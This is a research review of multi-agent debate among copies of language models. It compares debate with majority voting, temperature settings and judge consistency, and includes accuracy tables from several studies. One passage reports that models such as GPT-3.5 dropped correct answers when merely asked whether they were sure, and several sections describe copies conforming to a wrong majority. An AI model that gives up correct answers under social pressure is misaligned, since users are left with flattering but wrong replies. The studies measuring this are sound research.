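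| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote also had a higher average than debates in which each copy read only some of the others' answers, or in which a central agent combined the answers. The vote used only five answers, while a two-round debate produces fifteen, so debate had the larger budget.

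For Qwen, though, the whole difference between the vote and the two-round debate comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averages 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still leads the debate by about 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded.

The preference set is the closest of the seven to the 2023 experiment, because each question asks which of two texts is more helpful and less harmful. Debate did slightly better than the vote, with 52.3% to 52.7% against 49.7% for Llama, and 49.7% to 50.7% against 48.7% for Qwen. But with two options per question and 300 questions, none of these scores is clearly better than guessing. Three copies of GPT-4 scored 56.1% on the same kind of question by voting and 54.6% after three rounds of debate.

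The way a program extracts the final answer from a response can also change which method scores higher. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers using the rules from an earlier debate experiment, debate beat the vote on school mathematics by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told every copy to write its final answer in a fixed format, so that the program rarely missed it, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%.

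To test the theorem itself, the researchers tracked the average accuracy of the five copies over five rounds and described the results as "essentially flat". That was true of some tests, such as medicine, where Qwen stayed at 80%, and one of the common-sense sets, where it went from 82% to 83%. In formal logic, however, it fell from 49% to 40%. The series also seems to start after the first exchange, since Qwen's first figure for arithmetic is 54%, while a single copy answering alone scored 81%. Most of the loss in accuracy may therefore have occurred before the first measurement.

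Choi and colleagues also made a more direct check. Starting from the same answers to the formal logic questions, they ran the next round five times and compared the average accuracy before and after. Across six comparisons, the change in average accuracy ranged from −0.5 to +2.3 points. Together, these tests are good evidence that ordinary debate seldom raises the accuracy of the individual copies, but weaker evidence that it does no harm.

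Harmful flips greatly reduce accuracy. In one variant, any copy that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate, which sets h to zero. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, six points above the vote. This variant needs an answer key, so nobody could use it in practice. Two practical substitutes, which protected or spread the majority's answer, raised the five-round average to about 75% or 76%, better than ordinary debate but still below the vote.

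### Whether an argument counts for more than a vote

In the counting model, every argument adds one to a count, however good or bad it is. If language models give more weight to good arguments than to bad ones, discussion should raise their belief in the right answer. The theorem leaves this possibility out, so experiments are needed to find out whether the theorem applies to real models.

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* makes the opposite assumption to the martingale theorem, and proves that debate among judge models is more accurate than simply combining their separate verdicts. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) set out the assumptions of both theorems in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. The debate theorem treats each response as evidence about a hidden concept behind the question, and assumes that at least one opening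 response fits the true concept better than any false one. An agent that reads such a response is then more likely to be right than it would be without it. Under some further conditions, debate is more accurate than a vote over the opening answers.

Yoa and colleagues regard the two theorems as compatible because they describe different situations. The second applies only if right answers come with more convincing evidence than wrong ones, and whether they do is the point in dispute. It also compares the debate with a vote over the opening answers alone, which uses less compute than the debate.

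*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out another limit of the martingale theorem. The theorem applies only to a fixed list of answers, so it doesn't cover open-ended writing, where debate might still improve quality. This limit doesn't exempt pairwise judging, because the judge must write 1 or 2.

There is good evidence that language models can respond to the content of an argument. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argue for opposite answers and a third decides between them. A judge that only counted votes would always face a tie and be right half the time, but the judges were right 75.6% of the time. More capable judges were also better at identifying the correct argument. However, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, whereas a copy in self-discussion has no such private source.

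The copies also have no private sources in an example from *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked five copies of a model they had trained for debate which phase the Moon must be in if it sets at noon. Two chose a waning crescent, two chose a full moon, and one chose the right answer, third quarter. That copy rated its confidence 2 out of 10, no higher than any other copy's. After reading all the responses, one of the copies that had chosen a full moon switched to third quarter, citing the reasoning of the copy that had answered correctly. The vote counts and stated confidence would not have led it to that answer.

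An argument can also have more influence than its quality justifies. Liu and colleagues describe a debate about simplifying (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which equals 2k + 2. One copy reached that expression but then gave the coefficient of k, 2, as its final answer. During the debate, more copies switched to the wrong answer. The wrong solutions averaged about 7,100 tokens in the opening round, compared with 2,200 for the right ones, and the researchers suspect that the long solutions dominated the shared text.

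Zhu and colleagues cite *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) for the argument that language models struggle to recognise and ignore poor contributions to a discussion. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) adds that an agent can move towards a wrong answer even when its peers' solutions contain useful information.

To allow for all this, Liu and colleagues add a term to the counting model for what they call private critique. After reading its peers' answers, an agent adds some counts of its own, and δ is the amount that goes to the right answer minus the amount its present belief would predict. Its expected belief then changes by δ/(S + C), where S is the old total and C is all the counts added in the round, both from peers' answers and by the agent itself. Suppose the agent with counts of 3 and 2 reads one answer and adds one count of its own, of which 0.8 goes to the right answer. Then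 δ is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and its expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.629. A negative δ would lower it. Each further round has a smaller effect because the total keeps growing.

They then looked for this effect in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained to solve mathematics problems alone. After five copies debated for one round, 5.3% of all answers had changed from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong, averaged over four sets of problems. Individual accuracy thus rose by 2.0 points, which is better than a redraw. But the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 52.8% to 52.9%, as one would expect if the answers had become more alike.

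Liu and colleagues next trained the model on pairs of its own conflicting solutions, rewarding it for ending at the right answer. The net gain from flips rose to 7.2 points, and debate raised the vote from 54.2% to 57.7%. So a model can learn to tell good arguments from bad ones, at least in mathematics. This ability did not carry over well to the preference questions, where, after the same training, the vote went from 49.5% before debate to 48.9% after it.

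### Diverse answers and stated confidence

Zhu and colleagues accept that ordinary debate leaves expected belief unchanged, and propose two ways to overcome this. The simpler one changes only the opening answers. The model writes ten instead of five, and a program keeps five with as many different final answers as possible. Coverage, the share of questions on which at least one of the five is right, rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama3.1-8B.

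Their proof that this helps assumes that debates with more distinct opening answers succeed at least as often as those with fewer. Pairwise judging gives a reason to doubt that assumption. If two independent copies are each right 70% of the time, both will be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so when they agree they are right 84% of the time. When they disagree, choosing between their verdicts at random is right only half the time. Adding a dissenting verdict guarantees that one of the verdicts is right, but the copies still have to recognise which one.

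The results reflect this difficulty. Debate with a diverse start beat a plain vote in 11 of 16 comparisons across eight question sets and two models. On the full MMLU test, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored about two points lower than the vote with both models. Across 26,624 debates without the diverse start, the correlation between the diversity of the opening answers and the gain from debate was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Both correlations are statistically significant, but each accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the gain.

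The other change is to make each copy state its confidence from 0 to 10, so that a confident answer can count for more than a hesitant one. Suppose the agent with counts of 3 and 2 adds a full count when its peer is right but only half a count when its peer is wrong, because the peer is less sure of its mistakes. Its belief becomes 0.667 with probability 0.6 and 0.545 with probability 0.4, so its expected belief is 0.618. Zhu and colleagues prove that expected belief never falls, and sometimes rises, as long as more confident answers are right more often.

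Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so the researchers trained the copies to state their confidence accurately and to use one another's stated confidence. At one stage the copies stopped responding to one another's reasoning and wrote only a final answer, so the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree". The trained copies beat the vote in 15 of the 16 comparisons, and in all 16 when they also had a diverse start. The largest gain from confidence alone was on a set of difficult science questions, where Llama's score rose from 29.0% to 35.2%. On the full MMLU test the gains were only 0.5 and 0.9 points.

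Rewarding accurate confidence seems to have helped. When Zhu and colleagues trained the model to choose the right answer without that reward, it beat the vote in only eight comparisons, even with a diverse start. But the comparison with the vote was unequal, because five copies writing in five rounds produce 25 answers, while the vote used five from a model without the extra training.

Yoa and colleagues use confidence to decide whether to hold a discussion. One leading agent answers alone, and the program consults another agent only if the token probabilities in that answer suggest uncertainty. The method used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent. Their proof that accuracy improves assumes that a consultation does no harm on average when none of the agents consulted has a good, correct response. The proof therefore does not cover a large part of the problem of harmful flips.

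The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 copies of 2023 differed only in temperature. They had no selected set of opening answers and no training in stating their confidence. Zhu and colleagues also tried temperature as a source of diversity. Among five answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the average number of distinct answers rose from 1.18 at T = 0.8 to 1.45 at T = 1.0, but was 1.42 at T = 1.2, where accuracy also fell by two points. At T = 1.2, the model varied its wording and reasoning, and sometimes switched to Chinese or Korean, but often reached the same answer.

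## Whether a difference in temperature matters: two tests from 2026

Li and colleagues never paired two copies at the same temperature, so their results can't show whether the difference in temperature contributed anything. It might have helped by making the copies disagree more often, giving them more to resolve through discussion, or by leading them to make different mistakes.

More disagreement doesn't require different temperatures. The judge in the earlier example writes "1" 88% of the time at T = 0.2 and 62% of the time at T = 0.8. One copy at each temperature disagree in 41% of attempts, compared with 21% for two copies at 0.2 and 47% for two copies at 0.8. An experimenter who wanted more disagreement would therefore do better to run both copies at 0.8.

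Only experiments can show whether copies at different temperatures make usefully different mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues tested many models over a narrow range of temperatures, while Pecher (2026), in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, tested one model over a very wide range.

### Twenty-three models between 0.5 and 1

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether debate works because the participants differ. They ran 23 open models, with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, on five tasks. Four tasks had 100 problems each, covering arithmetic, school word problems, exam questions from MMLU, and common-sense questions. The fifth was to write biographies of 40 computer scientists. They chose small models because these still have room to improve.

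In the basic debate, three copies of one model answered over three rounds, at temperatures evenly spaced from 0.5 to just below 1 (presumably about 0.5, 0.67 and 0.83). The researchers ran two versions of the equal-budget control, a vote over nine independent samples. In one, every sample was at T = 1, and in the other, the temperatures were spread over the same range as in the debate. Comparing the debate with the second version shows the effect of the exchange, while the difference between the two votes shows the effect of spreading the temperatures.

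The next table gives average accuracy over the 23 models, using the spread version of the control. The last row leaves out the biographies.

| Task | One copy | Debate | Nine independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Exam questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Biographies | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% |
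| Mean of the first four | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate was significantly better than one copy on every scored task except arithmetic, where 13 of the models already got everything right alone. It did not differ significantly from the vote on three tasks and scored 2.3 points lower on common sense. It also took 1.6 times as long to run. The one-copy figures may include some revision, because the protocol had a lone copy double-check its answer.

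A majority vote can't combine nine biographies, so for the control the researchers pooled the claims from all nine, which dilutes the effect of one bad draft. Judge models checked each claim against a reference article, and the score is the share of checkable claims that the article supported. The control scored 10 points higher than a single copy. The researchers attribute 8.0 of those points to the number of biographies and 2.0 to the spread of temperatures. Those 2.0 points are the best sign in the study that different temperatures help, but the study reports no significance test for them.

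On the four scored tasks, spreading the temperatures lowered the vote's accuracy by 0.11 to 0.41 points, depending on whether the vote used 9, 15 or 21 samples. Each comparison covers 92 model-task combinations, or 9,200 attempts at a problem. None of the changes was significant (the smallest p-value was 0.34), and accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 points on any task. If that p-value belongs to the largest change, the standard error is about 0.4 points, and a true benefit of one point would be unlikely.

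The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of self-discussion. First, the two versions differed in average temperature as well as spread, since one ran entirely at 1 and the other averaged about 0.75. Samples at lower temperatures are more alike, which can weaken a vote, so the lower average could have hidden a small benefit from variety. Second, the comparison covers only votes. All the basic debates used spread temperatures, so the study has no matching debate in which every copy ran at the same temperature.

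*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) comes closer to testing temperature within a debate. It reports debates between identical copies of Qwen2.5-7B, first at T = 0.4 and then at T = 0.7. The copies disagreed more at the start at 0.7, but their final accuracy didn't change significantly. On a set of hard arithmetic word problems, debate at 0.7 reached 59.3% accuracy, while copies that revised alone reached 60.7%. The debating copies also gave in to their peers slightly more often on these problems than at 0.4.

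Making the participants differ more did not help in Ferreira and colleagues' tests. When each copy had its own persona, such as a Baroque music theorist or a quantum physicist, mean accuracy on the scored tasks fell to 81.9%. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy more than three very different ones, so the drop seems to come from playing a role at all. Across 80 teams of three different models, debates scored on average 1.04 points below a vote over nine answers from the same models. A few arrangements scored higher than their votes, by at most 2.8 points. A different temperature is unlikely to give debate a general advantage over voting if neither different roles nor different models do.

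### Two corrective flips for every harmful one

Ferreira and colleagues also found that participants in a debate switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 7.6% of all cases and from the right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Individual accuracy therefore rose by 3.6 points. The martingale theorem predicts that the two shares are equal, so debate did better than sampling the answers again.

This could happen even if the participants didn't recognise good arguments. Suppose that three copies are each right 70% of the time, independently, on questions with two options, and that each copy then adopts the majority's answer. A copy corrects itself when it is wrong and both others are right, which happens in 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 14.7% of cases. It makes a harmful flip when it is right and both others are wrong, which happens in 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 6.3% of cases. Following the majority therefore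 produces about two corrective flips for each harmful one, similar to the ratio in the study. Two copies that disagree have no majority to follow, so they can't improve this way at the start of a self-discussion.

When the opening-round majority was wrong, teams of copies ended with the right answer 42.9% of the time, and teams of different models 63.7%. Following the majority can't explain these corrections, but they would be stronger evidence of good reasoning if the researchers had also reported how often debate overturned a correct majority.

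Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. The researchers varied the number of rounds in ten teams of different models. Average accuracy was 84.6% with one round, 87.2% with two and 87.4% with three, and it stayed about the same through round five. The one-round figure comes from a vote over three answers given before any exchange, so reading the others' answers once added 2.6 points. It also required three more answers per question. The three weakest models gained most from that exchange, rising from 61.5% to 74.2%, but then lost some of the gain. Teams of copies might behave differently, because no copy has a stronger partner to learn from.

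### Errors that looked like results

An early version of the comparison made debate look worse than voting because some debates ran out of room in the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can handle at once. Debate trailed a vote with the same temperatures by 1.84 points over 276 combinations of model, task and team size. A debate's transcript grows in every round, and some reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens per turn. Once the transcript nearly filled the window, the model had no room to write and returned an empty answer, which the scoring program marked wrong.

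This affected five of the 23 models. In debates among seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, 93% to 100% of the final answers were empty on three of the tasks. Debate's deficit shrank to 0.30 points when Ferreira and colleagues left out the affected runs, and was 0.06 points when they repeated those runs with a window of about 131,000 tokens. The accuracies in the table include this correction.

Another fault favoured debate on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Debate seemed to beat the vote by 3.2 points, though the lead was not significant. The software set each model's reasoning limit by looking for certain words in its name, and it missed eight reasoning models, which were limited to 4,096 tokens instead of 40,960. Independent samples often hit the limit before reaching an answer, while copies in a debate could fall back on a peer's answer. With the full limit, one copy scored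 49.1%, debate 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

Both faults were about as large as the effects researchers usually look for in debate experiments. A difference of two or three points between debate and voting therefore means little until someone has checked for empty and unfinished answers.

### Five copies of GPT-4o-mini from 0 to 2

In a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, Pecher tested whether language models reason better when they argue with others than when they think alone, as people do according to one theory from psychology. One set of experiments used five copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Pecher intended temperature to stand in for reasoning ability, with the copies at the highest temperatures as the weak reasoners.

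The copies answered 25 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In each of three rounds, every copy criticised every other copy's answer and then revised its own. Pecher told the critics to point out errors but did not ask whether they agreed. One run took 2,000 prompts, and Pecher repeated each condition three times.

There were three controls:

- The critics wrote about a random subject instead of the answer.
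- Each copy revised its answers without any criticism.
- The copies received real criticism, but the prompt told them to ignore it and answer as before.

In the real debate, copies at higher temperatures started with lower scores and slowly caught up, and the copy at T = 1.5 improved most. When the criticism was irrelevant, this improvement almost disappeared. The copy at 1.5 may have learned from the others' criticism, but it also improved, more slowly, when it revised alone. When the prompt told the copies to ignore criticism, the scores rose and fell without a steady trend.

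Pecher's explanation is that the high-temperature copies had more knowledge than their output could show. When asked what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, the copy at T = 2 began a normal sentence about myths and facts, then produced unrelated words, some of them from other languages. A copy at T = 1.5 could gradually repair its output by rereading its earlier answers, which requires no second participant. Pecher concluded that temperature is a poor substitute for reasoning ability.

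A calculation shows why this happens so suddenly. Suppose that one sensible token has a score 20 points above each of 100,000 unsuitable ones. The model picks an unsuitable token about once in 700,000 steps at T = 0.8, once in 5,000 at T = 1, in 14% of steps at T = 1.5, and in 82% at T = 2. Real scores vary much more, but the example shows how a model can write fluently at T = 0.8 and incoherently at T = 2.

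The repair explanation doesn't explain why the copies that received irrelevant criticism hardly improved, since they could also reread their earlier answers. Perhaps the irrelevant text, some of it garbled by the critics with the highest temperatures, interfered. The differences could also be due to chance. With 25 questions, each one is worth 4 points, and a score of 70% has a standard error of about 9 points. Repeating the same questions three times doesn't reduce the error that comes from which questions were chosen. Pecher charts the results without significance tests and describes them as suggestive.

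### Identical copies at three sizes

Pecher also ran debates among four identical copies of a single model, using Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion) and Mistral Large (675 billion) in turn. Each group debated 50 TruthfulQA questions for four rounds, again with three repetitions. None of the groups improved. Their scores stayed largely the same, and any change in the two smaller models' scores was a slight drop.

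By contrast, when four different models debated 100 questions, the group's performance rose overall. Three of the four changed little when they revised alone, and the fourth, Mistral Large, got worse after the first revision. Pecher concluded from this that debate needs participants with different beliefs. However, the experiments did not include a vote over independent samples. Ferreira and colleagues' results for mixed teams suggest that a vote among the four models might have done as well as the debate.

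The runs with identical copies are too small to rule out a modest gain. At 70% accuracy on 50 questions, the standard error is about 6.5 points, although comparing scores on the same questions before and after debate is more precise. The three models also come from different companies, so size isn't the only difference between them. Still, the smallest model did not show the large gain that the 2023 paper reported for its weakest model.

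### What follows for a pair at 0.2 and 0.8

Ferreira and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because it is based on 9,200 attempts for each vote size, while Pecher's temperature experiment used 25 questions. Their temperatures ranged from 0.5 to 1, which includes the hot variant from 2023 but not the cool one. Lowering one copy's temperature to 0.2 would widen the gap between the copies, but mostly by making that copy repeat its most likely answer. That seems unlikely to help, since a spread from 0.5 to 1 did not.

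Pecher's temperature range includes both 0.2 and 0.8, but the copy that improved most ran at 1.5. It likely improved so much because its output had been garbled, which rarely happens at 0.8. Its improvement therefore gives no reason to expect a pair at 0.2 and 0.8 to improve.

Mixing temperatures can help when the aim is to get at least one right answer from many attempts. Wu and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per problem at each of twelve temperatures, plus one at T = 0. Together these solved 7.3 percentage points more problems than 1,024 samples at T = 0.6. The mixture used about twelve times as many samples, but on one set of competition problems, drawing that many at a single temperature solved no more problems than 1,024 did. Average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature. The gain came from hard problems that a model solves very rarely, and at some temperatures not at all.

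Orly and colleagues work out when such a mixture is worthwhile. Suppose one problem is best attempted at a low temperature and another at a high one. Each attempt at a problem has a small chance P of success at that problem's best temperature, almost none at the other's, and a chance C at a compromise between the two. With K attempts per problem, splitting them equally between the two temperatures leaves a problem unsolved with probability about e^(−PK/2), while making them all at the compromise leaves it unsolved with probability about e^(−CK). Splitting is therefore better only if P is more than twice C. For example, if the best temperature gives a 6% chance, the compromise must give less than 3% for splitting to be better.

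In their tests on four models, most problems had wide, overlapping ranges of good temperatures, so this condition rarely held. The best possible mixture beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for some numbers of samples. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature to suit the number of samples.

In any case, a pair of judges can't benefit in this way, because one of the two possible verdicts must be right and the difficulty is telling which.

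### Temperature changes consistency more than accuracy

Judge models repeat their verdicts less often at higher temperatures. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each at T = 1. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the model's own most common verdict on that pair. At T = 0, over ten repetitions, the figures were 2.8% and 7.9%. The answers in each pair were of similar quality, which makes changes more likely, and their order varied at random, so position bias may account for some of the changes. Summing up earlier work, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that judges repeat their verdict more than 95% of the time at T = 0 and as little as 70% of the time at T = 1.

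Much of the inconsistency comes from a few close cases. For half of Yagubyan's pairs, no more than 4% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed from its usual verdict, but for about a quarter of the pairs, more than 20% differed. This helps explain why making a judge more consistent need not make it more accurate. If the judge's usual verdict is right in 55% of the unstable cases, cutting the share of unusual verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% raises accuracy by only about one percentage point.

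Several studies have also found that judgements are less consistent at higher temperatures but similarly accurate. *LLM4Trust* (2026) found that judgements about whom to trust were more consistent at low temperatures, but found no clear link between temperature and accuracy. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of its scores for one response rose from 0.07 at T = 0 to 1.01 at T = 1, but the ranking by average score had a correlation of about 0.88 with the correct order at every temperature. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 1,151 physics answers with almost the same average error at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

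*Rating Roulette* (2025) is a partial exception, because two judge models agreed less well with people when the researchers turned sampling off. This is in the same direction as the advantage of the higher-temperature variants in 2023, but the researchers compared some randomness with none, so the result is only weak evidence about the difference between temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8.

Some kinds of inconsistency don't depend on temperature. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable two Qwen3 models were when they compared the same pair of answers. On difficult pairs, the smaller model's instability score was 0.379 at both T = 0.1 and T = 0.9. A measure like this may mainly reflect systematic faults, such as position bias, which a lower temperature doesn't remove.

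Temperature also has little effect on how much different judges disagree. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) compared how judges from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families scored writing at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. The correlations between judges hardly changed, and even at temperature 0 they rarely exceeded 0.80. Different models therefore disagree for reasons other than chance, and changing one model's temperature is no substitute for adding a different model.

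Lowering the temperature hasn't made discussion help the better model, even when the two models are different. Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, had pairs of leading models from different companies discuss 200 medical questions. The accuracy of the better model in each pair fell from 80.3% to 77.7% on average. In further runs at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.5, the better model again made no significant gain.

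Whether a cool copy holds to its verdict more firmly than a hot one matters when the two disagree. *Ask Again, Then Fail* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found no clear link between temperature and firmness across three models and three sets of questions. The researchers challenged models that had just given a right answer. On a set of yes-or-no questions, they asked the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 whether it was sure, without offering any argument against its answer. It abandoned 70% of its right answers at T = 0, 67% at T = 0.5 and 70% at T = 1. Google's PaLM 2 abandoned 61% at T = 0, 6% at T = 0.4 and 28% at T = 1.

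## Teams of identical models compared with models revising alone

A copy may change its verdict in a discussion simply because it was asked to answer again, as GPT-3.5 did when researchers asked whether it was sure. *The Cost of Consensus* tests this by comparing copies that debate with copies that revise alone. In another control, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems.

### Ten copies, three conditions

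The researchers formed teams of ten copies of one small open model: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B. The main runs used a temperature of 0.4. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of exam questions in physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 of the GSM-Hard problems. All other tests used 100 questions, and the researchers ran each test three times.

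In the first round every copy answers alone. In the second and third rounds, each copy sees its own previous answer and may keep or change it. The three conditions differ in what else the prompt contains:

- **Debate:** the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning, with a warning that they may be wrong.
- **Unrelated reasoning:** reasoning that copies wrote about other problems. This tests the effect of a longer prompt.
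- **Solo revision:** nothing from any other copy.

In every condition, the ten final answers go to a vote. Solo revision here means that ten copies revise separately and then vote, which is a stronger method than one model rereading its own work. All three conditions produce 30 answers per question but use different numbers of tokens. The table gives accuracy, with tokens per question in brackets.

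| Questions and model | One copy, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Solo revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6% (207) | 58.8% (18,240) | 63.2% (13,410) | 61.0% (5,396) |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7% (760) | 20.7% (23,816) | 31.3% (21,272) | 48.3% (10,707) |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7% (252) | 39.3% (17,809) | 40.3% (15,363) | 41.0% (5,335) |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3% (253) | 60.7% (17,401) | 65.0% (14,067) | 66.7% (6,170) |
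| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7% (786) | 62.0% (28,631) | 65.3% (21,729) | 65.3% (12,831) |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0% (290) | 45.0% (18,723) | 43.7% (15,500) | 47.7% (7,009) |

Debate scored lower than solo revision in all six rows and used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because the copies had to read one another's answers. In five rows, it also scored lower than a comparison that used solutions to unrelated problems. The researchers suggest that these solutions may have supplied useful arithmetic steps. Even so, arguments about the problem being solved should have helped more.

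Some of these gaps are more certain than others. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, the gap between debate and solo revision is nearly 28 points, far too large to be chance. Qwen's gap on the same set is only 2.2 points, but it comes from more than 1,000 problems and is probably real. The MMLU-Hard results are less certain because each rests on only 100 questions, asked three times. Ministral's gap there is ten answers in 300. The paper reports a p-value of 0.002 for it, but the test it names can't give a value below 0.004 for a gap of that size. Neither of Llama's gaps is significant.

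Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard was more than twice as high after debate as with a single answer, but solo revision raised it slightly more. The single answers were also at a disadvantage, because the first prompt asked for no more than four lines and the revision prompts did not. In a separate test, the researchers told one copy to work carefully and check its answer. With this prompt, Qwen scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard, Ministral 70.0% and Llama 46.7%. Each score was higher than the same model's debate score and took at most a tenth of the tokens. On GSM-Hard, the careful prompt helped Qwen and Llama but lowered Ministral's score to 18.7%.

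An early version of the MMLU-Hard test made debate look much worse because it limited each answer to 350 tokens. In the last round, 82% of the answers from Ministral's debating copies were cut off before they gave a final choice, and debate trailed solo revision by 26 points. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced the gap to about 3 points. Cut-off answers don't explain Ministral's poor result on GSM-Hard, where the program could read more than 99% of the answers.

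Debate had its best result in a small test with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. On MMLU-Hard, ten copies scored 86% by voting on their first answers, 87% after solo revision and 90% after debate. But on GSM-Hard, debate scored 72.0% and solo revision 73.6%. Each set had only 100 questions, so either difference could be due to chance.

### Three measures of failure

*The Cost of Consensus* attributes debate's poor results to three kinds of failure and measures each one. The first measure is the share of copies that adopt the majority answer from the previous round. The second is the share of right answers that copies abandon after reading their peers' answers. The third is the share of questions on which at least one copy is right but the vote is wrong, which equals the team's coverage minus its accuracy. The table gives all three for debate, along with the share of wrong answers that copies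 corrected.

| Questions and model | Copies with the majority answer | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 73.4% | 6.9% | 18.8% | 5.7 points |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 26.5% | 70.0% | 10.7% | 32.3 points |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 58.4% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 9.3 points |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 85.5% | 12.9% | 18.9% | 13.7 points |
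| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 80.5% | 14.8% | 17.7% | 19.0 points |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 70.2% | 21.4% | 15.8% | 24.3 points |

The first measure overstates conformity. The paper defines it as the chance that a copy abandons its own reasoning for the majority answer, but notes elsewhere show that it counts every copy with that answer, including those that started with it. Ten copies that all answered correctly and never changed their answers would score 100%.

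A better test is to compare how much the copies agree after debate with how much they agree after revising alone. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90.1% of Qwen's copies gave their team's most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after solo revision. On GSM-Hard the figures were 83.5% and 73.0%. The increase was larger for Llama, at 16 to 21 points, while Ministral's agreement was 13 points lower after debate on GSM-Hard and almost the same on MMLU-Hard. Reading their peers' answers made the copies of Qwen and Llama more alike, but by much less than the 85.5% figure suggests.

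The second measure is the rate of harmful flips, meaning the share of right answers that a model abandons. Ministral's rate on GSM-Hard was 70.0%, while no other rate was above 21.4%. Peers do not always cause these flips. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's copies abandoned 6.9% of their right answers when they debated and 6.2% when they revised alone.

On MMLU-Hard, copies of Qwen and Ministral corrected their wrong answers at a higher rate than they abandoned their right ones. The researchers conclude that the exchange helped individual copies and that voting then cancelled the benefit. But these copies were right about 60% of the time, so the correction rate had to be about 1.5 times the abandonment rate to break even. Qwen's ratio was 1.5 and Ministral's was 1.2, so the exchange did not make individual copies more accurate.

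The third measure can't show that debate destroys right answers, because solo revision did worse on it for all three models on MMLU-Hard. Solo revision lost 21.0 points in the vote for Qwen, 22.7 for Ministral and 41.7 for Llama. Coverage is also easy to achieve on these questions, because ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time. Ministral's results on GSM-Hard are better evidence of harm. In 100 of 300 cases, solo revision reached the right answer and debate did not. At least one debating copy had started with the right answer in 96 of those 100 cases, and most of the team had in 56.

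### A 7B model and a 32B model

The researchers also tried a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-32B, on 100 GSM-Hard problems.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, one answer | 25.6% | 51.5% |
| Debate | 58.8% | 58.6% |
| Unrelated reasoning | 63.2% | 59.0% |
| Solo revision | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Gain from debate | +33.2 points | +7.1 points |
| Gain from solo revision | +35.4 points | +11.5 points |
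| Copies with the majority answer | 73.4% | 95.4% |
| Right answers abandoned in debate | 6.9% | 0.0% |

The paper presents the rise from 73.4% to 95.4% as a sign that larger models may conform more. The larger model's copies did become nearly unanimous, and no team changed its answer between the second and third rounds. But discussion did not lead the copies to abandon any right answers.

The larger model gained much less than the smaller one from both debate and solo revision. Most of the difference in gains therefore comes from the larger model having fewer mistakes left to correct, not from peers. The larger model's 4.4-point gap between the two methods is only four or five problems in each run, which could be chance.

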